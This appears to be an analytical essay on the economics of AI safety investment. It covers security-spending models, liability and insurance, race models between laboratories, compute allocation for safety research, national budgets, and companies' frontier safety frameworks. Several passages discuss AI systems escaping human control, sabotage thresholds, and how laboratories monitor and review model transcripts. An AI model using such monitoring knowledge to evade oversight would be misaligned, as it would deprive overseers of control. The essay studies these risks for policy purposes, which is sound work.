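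The model also leaves out fixed costs, on the assumption that the company already has some security staff and equipment. If the company in the example first had to build a test laboratory for $1 million, its optimal spending would rise from 22% to 32% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, a known loss, and a company that cares only about average outcomes, not the risk of ruin.

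With curves from the second family, a company may do best to protect moderately vulnerable information and spend nothing on the most vulnerable, because spending there achieves so little. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, the company spends nothing if the starting risk is below about 10% or above about 70%. By the same logic, a developer that publishes its model's weights would not pay for filters that users can remove. This may make financial sense, but it leaves the danger in place. The economic model does not include the option of withholding the weights.

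Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophes. They limit the model to losses that a company can treat as ordinary business risks, and say it is not meant for protecting national or public assets. A company that feared ruin would spend more than the formula recommends. The model also counts only the company's own loss.

### Losses that fall on other people

Now suppose the incident would cost society $1 billion in all, of which the company would bear $100 million. The risk curve is the same, but the right value of L is ten times higher:

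0.1 × 1,000 ÷ (1 + z)² = 1

In this example, society would do best if the company spent $9 million a year, which would leave a 1% risk. The company stops at $2.16 million, which leaves a 3.2% risk, because it gains nothing from preventing the $900 million in losses that would fall on others (the externality). Spending another $6.84 million a year would reduce society's expected loss by $21.6 million.

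The company in this example has calculated correctly. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) similarly argues that externalities may lead private companies to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. Better risk estimates alone would not close the gap, since a company that knew the curve perfectly would still stop spending at $2.16 million.

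Under the British ALARP rule, the company would have to spend more than $9 million. With a disproportion factor of 10 applied to the full $1 billion, it would have to spend $30.6 million and reduce the risk to 0.32%. Making a company pay for all the harm it causes is therefore less strict than ALARP at that factor.

### Liability, fines, insurance and reputation

Governments can narrow the gap by making the company bear more of the loss. The next table applies the same risk curve to four situations. The last column is the sum of the company's spending and society's expected loss.

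| Situation | Loss the company bears | Spending | Remaining risk | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to others | $100 million | $2.16 million | 3.2% | $33.8 million |
| Courts award a fifth of the outside harm | $280 million | $4.29 million | 1.9% | $23.2 million |
| Full liability, but assets of only $300 million | $300 million | $4.48 million | 1.8% | $22.7 million |
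| Full liability and enough assets to pay | $1 billion | $9 million | 1% | $19 million |

On this curve, awarding victims a fifth of their losses removes more than two thirds of the avoidable cost to society. But victims may recover less than a fifth. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI systems that give legal help, notes that providers often limit their liability by contract and that the cost of proving a case often keeps victims from suing. A court could make up for rare lawsuits by awarding more than the actual harm in successful cases, if the company can pay.

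A fine of $900 million after an incident would give the company the same incentive as full liability. A regulator can also fine a company for missing safeguards before anything goes wrong, and that fine can be far smaller. The company saves about $4.7 million a year by spending $2.16 million instead of $9 million, after counting its own higher expected loss. If inspectors catch such underspending one year in ten, a fine of about $47 million would make it unprofitable. The regulator then has to know which safeguards are worth requiring, whereas liability leaves that decision to the company.

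Insurance turns a rare, large loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer covered the full $1 billion and set premiums equal to the expected loss, it would charge $31.6 million a year to a company that spent $2.16 million on safety, but only $10 million to one that spent $9 million. The company would save $21.6 million in premiums by spending $6.84 million more on safety. This works only if the insurer can judge the safeguards, because a fully insured company would have no financial reason to spend anything on safety if every developer paid the same premium.

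A company has more reason to spend on safety if customers would leave after an incident. If it expected to lose $200 million in future sales, its total loss would be $300 million and it would spend $4.48 million. But customers usually cannot see how much a company spends on safety. In the model in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Bank of Canada, 2024), companies spend too little on security for this reason, even though they can try to attract clients by signaling their spending. Either a minimum standard or a law that shifts losses from clients to companies corrects this in the model. Reputation also gives weak protection to non-customers, such as a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model's help.

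### Why bankruptcy limits liability

A company can't lose more than it owns. Legal scholars call a company "judgment-proof" when its assets would not cover the harm it might cause. The law professor Steven Shavell has argued that such a company disregards any liability above its assets. The company with $300 million therefore spends $4.48 million whether the possible harm is $1 billion or $100 billion. If the possible harm is $100 billion, the right amount to spend is $99 million, which would leave a risk of 0.1%. By spending only $4.48 million, the company leaves society with an expected loss of about $1.8 billion a year instead of $100 million.

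Higher damages cannot solve this, because the company already stands to lose everything. The problem is probably worst among start-ups, but no company could pay the damages for an epidemic that killed millions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the same effect in environmental liability and argues for compulsory insurance. Insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. Premiums make the company pay for the risk in advance, while it still has money.

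Insurers can go bankrupt too, so compulsory cover must be capped at an amount they can pay. They also need a reliable estimate of the risk to set a premium, and they don't have one for AI catastrophes. For the largest harms, rules that take effect before an incident are therefore more promising than payments afterwards. A minimum standard or a fine for missing safeguards can be enforced without relying on the company to survive a catastrophe.

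A company could also voluntarily spend the full $9 million. Its own total cost would rise from $5.32 million to $10 million a year, and a rival that stopped at $2.16 million would have $4.7 million more to spend on its product. How much that matters depends on how strongly the two companies compete.

### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

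If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has the same chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting where the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

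When the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams, μ = 2 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Later research by Emery-Xu and colleagues found that publishing capabilities reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The earlier result is therefore not a robust argument against making developers publish their progress.

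The model leaves out money, customers and time. In it, a team's only reason to be careful is that a disaster would spoil its own victory. The percentages follow from the chosen values of μ, e and n, so they are illustrations of how the incentives work, not forecasts.

### The price of computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, added a budget to the race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p improves its chance of winning, and safety s is the odds that it does not cause a disaster:

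p = B × (computing for performance)^β

s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B are constants, while α and β describe how fast safety and performance grow with computing power. The size of the safety tax is θ. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

In this model, with identical developers, raising the price of chips to slow the race improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead a developer to double the computing it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19%. A tax on chips would therefore improve safety in the first case and reduce it in the second. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how computing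 power improves safety than on how it improves performance, so nobody can yet say which case applies.

Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put safety first. A small one may increase the danger, even if it goes to a developer that fears disaster more than its rivals do, since the rivals may neglect safety to keep up. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the winner having no reason to hurry once it has no competitors, which is doubtful for a company with investors. They checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

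### How long to wait

A developer can also reduce risk by slowing down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the stopping rule to time instead of money. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A slower laboratory gives safety research more time to accumulate, but it earns its profits later and may lose a commercial prize to a faster rival. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

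Another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the accumulated hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the hurdle:

hurdle under a common rule for all laboratories = r

hurdle for a racing laboratory = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the rate at which profits lose value for each month of delay, κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Each laboratory multiplies r by N because it counts only its own share, one Nth, of the hazard its speed creates. The second part of the formula comes from the contest for the prize. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.25% under a common rule and about 8.3% in a race.

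| Situation | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at each of the other two | not given | 57% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

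A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk by only 27% as much as a common rule setting the same pace would. If all three laboratories had to raise safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25%, with no limit on speed, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. Voluntary audits such as those in the White House Accord do not remove the incentive to hurry.

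The figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that the laboratories would choose to spend half of their computing power on capabilities. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces that chance to about 4%, but the contest explains less of the gap and the uncounted share of the hazard explains more. The common rule also maximises the laboratories' joint value without counting anyone else's losses. A rule that included those losses would presumably require the laboratories to go even slower.

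Gan finds one other way to reach the pace of the common rule, which is for every laboratory to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. This is a theoretical benchmark rather than a practical plan, because publication takes time, laboratories keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

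### Model providers and the companies that build on them

For many AI products, a provider trains a general-purpose model and another company adapts it, for example into a chatbot for travel agents. Either company can pay for safety work, so each may leave it to the other.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of their model, the two companies share revenue that rises with the product's safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. The table shows this version with revenue split equally, on an arbitrary scale.

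| Rule | Safety added by the provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the adapting company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the adapting company adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the provider has done. If the provider did nothing, safety would reach only 0.25, and both would lose revenue. Under a legal minimum of 0.49, the provider can stop spending on safety, because the adapting company has to make up the difference or leave the market. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and the lowest of them cuts safety by almost a quarter. Setting standards for both companies doubles safety and leaves both better off, because each can rely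 on the other to do its part.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reached a more favourable conclusion about competition. In the model, one provider serves several companies that compete for customers. Accidents, such as bad legal advice from a travel agent's chatbot, cost those companies money. Safety training makes accidents rarer, following a curve of the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so each company spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If five companies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of safety data, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for nearly twice as much data as would be best for the industry.

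Adding competitors does not always improve safety, because more competition also lowers each company's profits, and with them the amount it can gain from safety work. The provider may also spend too little, because it bargains over its fee and collects only part of the benefit its safety work creates. Suppose it collects half of that benefit through a subscription fee, and the usefulness of its data to the other companies grows with the square root of the amount. As long as those companies also invest, the provider gathers about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A minimum standard for the provider would raise total safety, though a very strict one could drive it out of the market. Fines would also raise safety spending but slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies would cost the government money.

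Weak standards do not backfire in Tsoy's model because the adapting companies add to the provider's safety work until it reaches a level that suits them. They already make up for a careless provider, so a legal minimum below that level changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the adapting company adds a fixed amount unless the law demands more, so the law lets the provider do less and leave the adapting company to make up the difference. A regulator could find out which account is closer to reality by checking whether companies do more safety work of their own when they switch to a less safe AI model.

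### Why the models disagree about competition

The models lead to opposite conclusions mainly because their assumptions differ on whether safety helps or hurts a company in the market and on who pays for accidents.

| Model | Effect of more safety or delay on the company's position | Who bears the harm | Includes catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Loeb | no competitors in the model | the company | no, explicitly excluded |
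| Armstrong and colleagues | lowers its chance of winning | the winning team loses its prize, and the others gain nothing | yes |
| Jensen and colleagues | uses computing power that could improve performance | all developers | yes |
| Gan | delay lowers its chance of the prize | all laboratories | yes |
| Laufer and colleagues | raises revenue | both companies, through lower revenue | no |
| Tsoy | lowers costs and wins sales | the company that uses the model | no, explicitly excluded |

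Tsoy's assumptions fit frequent, visible errors. A travel agency whose chatbot invents cancellation terms faces angry customers within days, and a competitor with a better chatbot can win them over. For harms like these, a company that applies the stopping rule to its own losses may spend fairly close to the right amount, although Tsoy's measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

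The race models fit a rare disaster better because customers cannot tell which developer has made an epidemic less likely, most victims would have no dealings with the company, and the damage would exceed its assets. None of the six models has been tested against data on what AI companies spend, so the strength of these effects is unknown. But the two in which the market rewards safety leave out catastrophe, so a developer cannot use them to argue that competition will make it careful enough about the worst harms.

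## Setting a safety budget for a laboratory or a country

A laboratory has limited money, staff and chips, so adding to its safety budget leaves less for developing stronger models or serving customers. A government can draw on the whole economy and can count harm to everyone, while a company counts only its own losses. There is no agreed method for setting either budget, and outsiders can see only part of what laboratories and governments spend now.

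### What they spend now

One of the few exact figures comes from Anthropic. Safety research took up about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the classifiers that guard its products. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so a laboratory could employ a large safety staff and still report a small share.

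Safety research's share of all Anthropic's computing is smaller still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the company's stock-market filing to show that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If all of that 73% were research, safety research would get about 4% of the total.

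OpenAI said its new safety monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The gap between this figure and Anthropic's 6% doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful, because OpenAI's figure is for monitoring, while Anthropic's is for research and excludes its safety classifiers.

Publications are another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to sort the titles of laboratories' publications into safety and other subjects. This method is easy to repeat, but it counts a short blog post as much as a year-long project. The result also depends on what each laboratory lists, since some list every paper and others list only what they select for their front page.

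All these measures depend on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a strict definition that counts any computing that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. Training on human ratings, which also makes a model more useful, would then not count as safety. Dean and Larsen believe thorough auditing could limit the error in such accounts to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the whole share Anthropic reported.

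Total investment in AI is far larger than any of these safety budgets. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year. The research group Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates from press reports that Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Six per cent of that training cost would be about $250 million.

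Government budgets are even smaller. IFP, an American think tank, urged Congress in 2026 to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal institute that assesses AI models. OpenAI spends that much on computing in about 15 hours. The $84 million is also about $1 for every $17,000 in Goldman Sachs's forecast.

### A promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge did not cover computing power added later, and OpenAI's capacity was about to grow roughly threefold a year. If OpenAI had used all of the pledged computing power without interruption while its total capacity tripled every year, the pledge would have come to about 2% of the computing power available to it over the four years.

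Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team to which OpenAI had promised a share of its computing power, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI had published no accounts that outsiders could use to check this.

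### What a country should pay

A country can start from the value of the lives at risk. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies apply when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, this is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, which Jones rounds to 5%. The calculation ignores future generations. It gives the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removes only part of it is worth less.

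Jones therefore built a model in which the result depends on how well the spending works. Humanity faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, normally ten years, and can lower it by spending beforehand:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^Y

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove. Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years makes Y equal to 0.1 and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.97%.

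The table shows the spending that Jones calculates to be best, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Modest concern for future generations | 29.5% |

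Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also drew ten million random combinations of values, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. It was zero mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP.

However, these results come from a January 2025 draft that Jones marks as preliminary, and they undercount the cost. The model treats ten years of lost consumption as if it were one. In the baseline, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and, by the formula, removes only two thirds of that risk. With the full cost included, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero.

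For a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The right budget is then 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk of extinction and 8.3% for a 5% risk. In a rough recalculation with Jones's ranges, only about 15% of the random combinations would justify any spending, or about half if the risk could be as high as 10%. The claim that most scenarios justify at least 1% of GDP therefore does not hold at the low risks Jones chose in order to be conservative. It is much stronger at 5% or 10%, the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. Concern for future generations also strengthens it.

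Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activities to avoid a disease with a mortality of about 0.3%. At the same price per unit of risk, avoiding a 1% risk of death would justify spending about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The comparison shows that societies accept large costs to avoid death, but Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People were also reacting to deaths they could see, and they knew that staying at home would help.

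For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of the worldwide AI investment that Goldman Sachs expects. Other countries would benefit from the protection without paying for it, so each country has a reason to leave the spending to others, much as a company does when its accidents hurt outsiders.

### When growth is worth the risk

An earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), asks whether people should build the technology at all if it would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. The answer depends heavily on θ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, but if θ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises.

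Jones's 2025 figures are enough for a simple illustration. A life worth 180 years of average consumption, with 40 years left to live, makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. If income is c times today's level, the well-being from a year of life is

θ = 1: 4.5 + ln c

θ = 2: 5.5 − 1/c

θ = 3: 5 − 1/(2c²)

All three equal 4.5 at today's income. People who care only about their own lives should accept a one-time risk of death δ in return for the higher income as long as

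(1 − δ) × (well-being at the higher income) ≥ 4.5

| θ | Income doubles | Income rises tenfold | Income rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 34% | 51% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% | 18% |
| 3 | 8% | 10% | 10% |

With θ at 1, people would accept an even chance of extinction for a hundredfold rise in income. With θ at 3, they would refuse any risk above 10%, however rich the survivors became. The table somewhat overstates the acceptable risks because it assumes that income rises immediately and would otherwise never grow. If income grew 10% a year, a tenfold rise would take about 24 years.

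Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes do. If AI doubled people's remaining years without making them any richer, they would accept a risk of up to 50%, whatever the value of θ. This is because well-being grows in proportion to the years added, while extra income soon adds very little to it. Jones similarly found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

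The 2025 paper sets θ at 2 and assumes that somebody will build AI, so the only question is how much to spend on making it safer. A better future is then a reason to spend more, since there is more to lose. The two papers are compatible, but the earlier one is easy to misuse because it compares building AI now with never building it. People's willingness to accept a 10% risk rather than lose AI altogether does not justify taking that risk if a safety budget or a few years' delay can remove much of it and keep most of the gains.

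### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Gan asks how a regulator should divide one laboratory's computing power. The model starts with 45% going to customers, 50% to research on more capable models and 5% to safety research. As in Gan's racing model, developing AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose control of AI.

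Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger:

danger per month = (danger at the current capability + danger per step × speed) × e^(−S)

Slower progress gives knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it also means more months of exposure at each level. When safety research gets a share s of the computing power, S grows each month by

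0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

Half of the learning comes from studying the models a laboratory already runs, which needs no dedicated computing. The other half depends on dedicated computing and has diminishing returns. With a 5% share of computing, eight months of work halves all the danger that follows, while with almost 15% it takes about six months. Tripling the computing therefore makes learning only a little over a third faster.

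In Gan's main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' service. Capability research keeps its 50%, and every new capability arrives on time.

| Rule | Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change of share | 25.8%, then 5% | 52% |
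| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules, so seven points of the reduction come from doing the safety work early. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against all the danger that comes later, and three quarters of the danger lies in the second half of capability development. Customers also lose less when computing is taken from them early, because they get less out of each chip while models are weaker. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14%.

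Each additional sacrifice has a smaller effect. The best rule that Gan found lowers the 75% to 34% if customers give up 34.5% of their services, and to 21% if they give up 69.1%. At those budgets, the best rules also slow capability research somewhat.

The 75% again comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan bases the effectiveness of safety research on the group's judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to 40%, treating that regime as equivalent to a 12-month pause. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore assumes that safety research works well and is not evidence that it does. The advice to start early is more reliable because it holds under a wide range of assumptions. It would reverse only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period as models improved.

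It is less certain that the computing for safety should come from customers. Taking it from capability research would delay the day when that research ends and its chips become available to customers. If customers could use all those chips at once, that delay would do more harm than taking computing from customers now. Otherwise, capability research should give up some computing too. The answer also changes when capability research already takes more than about 64% of the computing, since cutting a large share by one point causes little delay. Anthropic's filing suggests the company may be above 64%, although the 73% includes free users and internal use.

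The model has only one laboratory, and a regulator that can see and enforce every allocation. If one laboratory among several moved computing from its customers to safety, it would lose those customers to rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing, reports that Anthropic plans to let in outside evaluators but will not slow its development alone.

### Proposals for fixed shares

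Some researchers would require a minimum share instead of calculating one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's imaginary laboratory, where research of both kinds takes 55% of the computing, a third of that research would use about 18% of the total, slightly more than the best constant share in Gan's main comparison. To reach a third, Anthropic would have to raise its reported 6% more than fivefold, although some of its other spending might qualify as ethical use.

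The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes minimum shares of computing for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, limits on the models that laboratories may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. The United States and China would also cooperate to pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor pointed out in July 2026 that existing models could still drive years of growth during the pause, but compared the plan's political cooperation to a fairy tale.

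Dean and Larsen would limit capability research and leave laboratories freer to choose what replaces it. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66% of computing to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. IFP would act only if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and computing from the riskiest work to customers, new applications or safety. Waiting avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but someone has to choose the threshold and notice in time that a company has crossed it.

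A fixed share is simple to state, and Gan's results suggest that a regulator can choose one without knowing exactly how well safety research works. Gan tested constant shares under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work did not make models more capable, the share chosen in advance kept risk within 0.3 percentage points of the lowest level a fully informed regulator could have achieved. Where safety work did improve capabilities, the gap was as large as 5.9 points in the main case.

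The bigger weakness is that a company can relabel its work. Anthropic argues, in a statement quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, that computing power is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But an auditor who can see that 10,000 chips are running still has to decide what the experiment is for. Misclassified capability work is among the problems that worry Dean and Larsen most. They propose that companies publish their allocation, for example every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and that an independent auditor check it. If OpenAI had published such accounts after 2023, outsiders could have seen within months whether its safety team was getting its computing power.

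### When more money does not buy more safety

Money helps only if people know what to do with it. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, 1% of American GDP would pay for 290,000 people, many times the number who now work on AI safety. A sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise salaries and fund weak projects.

Both economic models allow for a shortage of safety methods. In Jones's formula, if money could remove only a tenth of the risk, unlimited spending would lower a 10% risk only to 9%. In Gan's model, if nine tenths of safety learning needed no dedicated computing, extra chips would achieve little, and slowing capability research would be the cheaper way to reduce risk. A shortage of methods can therefore be an argument for delay, since researchers with no use for more funding may still benefit from more time.

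AI systems might relieve the shortage of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. In an experiment described by IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. If that result carries over to other problems, a laboratory could convert computing power into safety research much more directly, and the share of its computing devoted to safety would better measure its safety effort.

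AI systems that match human experts or somewhat exceed them may do useful work that people can still check. Critics overlook these systems when they argue that a system weaker than human experts can't solve the hardest problems and that nobody could trust a much stronger one. Checking still takes human attention, however. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and IT之家 reports that only about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

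A country can also spend its safety budget outside AI laboratories. IFP also recommends spending on defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, where governments have more established methods and many more trained people. These defences would protect against some misuse of AI whichever company's model an attacker used, and would still be useful if AI turned out to pose little danger. They would do much less against an AI system that escaped human control, which is the danger in Gan's model.

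## How AI companies decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains however a laboratory divides its budget, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model anyway. The largest developers describe how they make that decision in safety frameworks, which cover severe dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published by December 2025.

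### Triggers, tests and signatures

The table sets out five of them. The first row is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current by Anthropic (2026) on 2 December. The other rows are based on the versions in force when METR made its comparison. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has issued five versions this year.

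| Company | What triggers stronger safeguards | What counts as enough | Who is responsible | Limit on the risk itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could help make chemical or biological weapons, sabotage its users' work or automate AI research | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
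| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | An "adequate" safety case | An internal governance body | None |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Risk brought down to a moderate level | Company leaders from several disciplines | None |
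| xAI | Test results on dangerous requests and on honesty | Results below set limits | A "risk owner" for each kind of danger | None, only limits on test results |

The companies measure dangerous abilities against different baselines. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology when it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as the market changes. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a catastrophe would depend on the particular model being assessed. If a rival already offers an equally capable model, Meta could conclude that its own does not reach a risk threshold.

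OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model with "High" ability, and also during development if the model has "Critical" ability. METR found conditions for halting release in all five frameworks, and conditions for halting development in all but xAI's.

Only xAI defines "enough" in a way an outsider could check. Its August 2025 framework allows release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons, and lies in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK. These limits are lenient. If a model at the limit answered 1 in 20 such requests at random, a person who tried 14 different wordings would have a better than even chance of getting an answer. At the other companies, careful people could easily disagree about whether an argument is strong or a safety case adequate, and the company's own employees decide.

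Anthropic's policy also contains numbers, but they describe abilities. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. If more computing and better methods normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective each year. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold does not apply when AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

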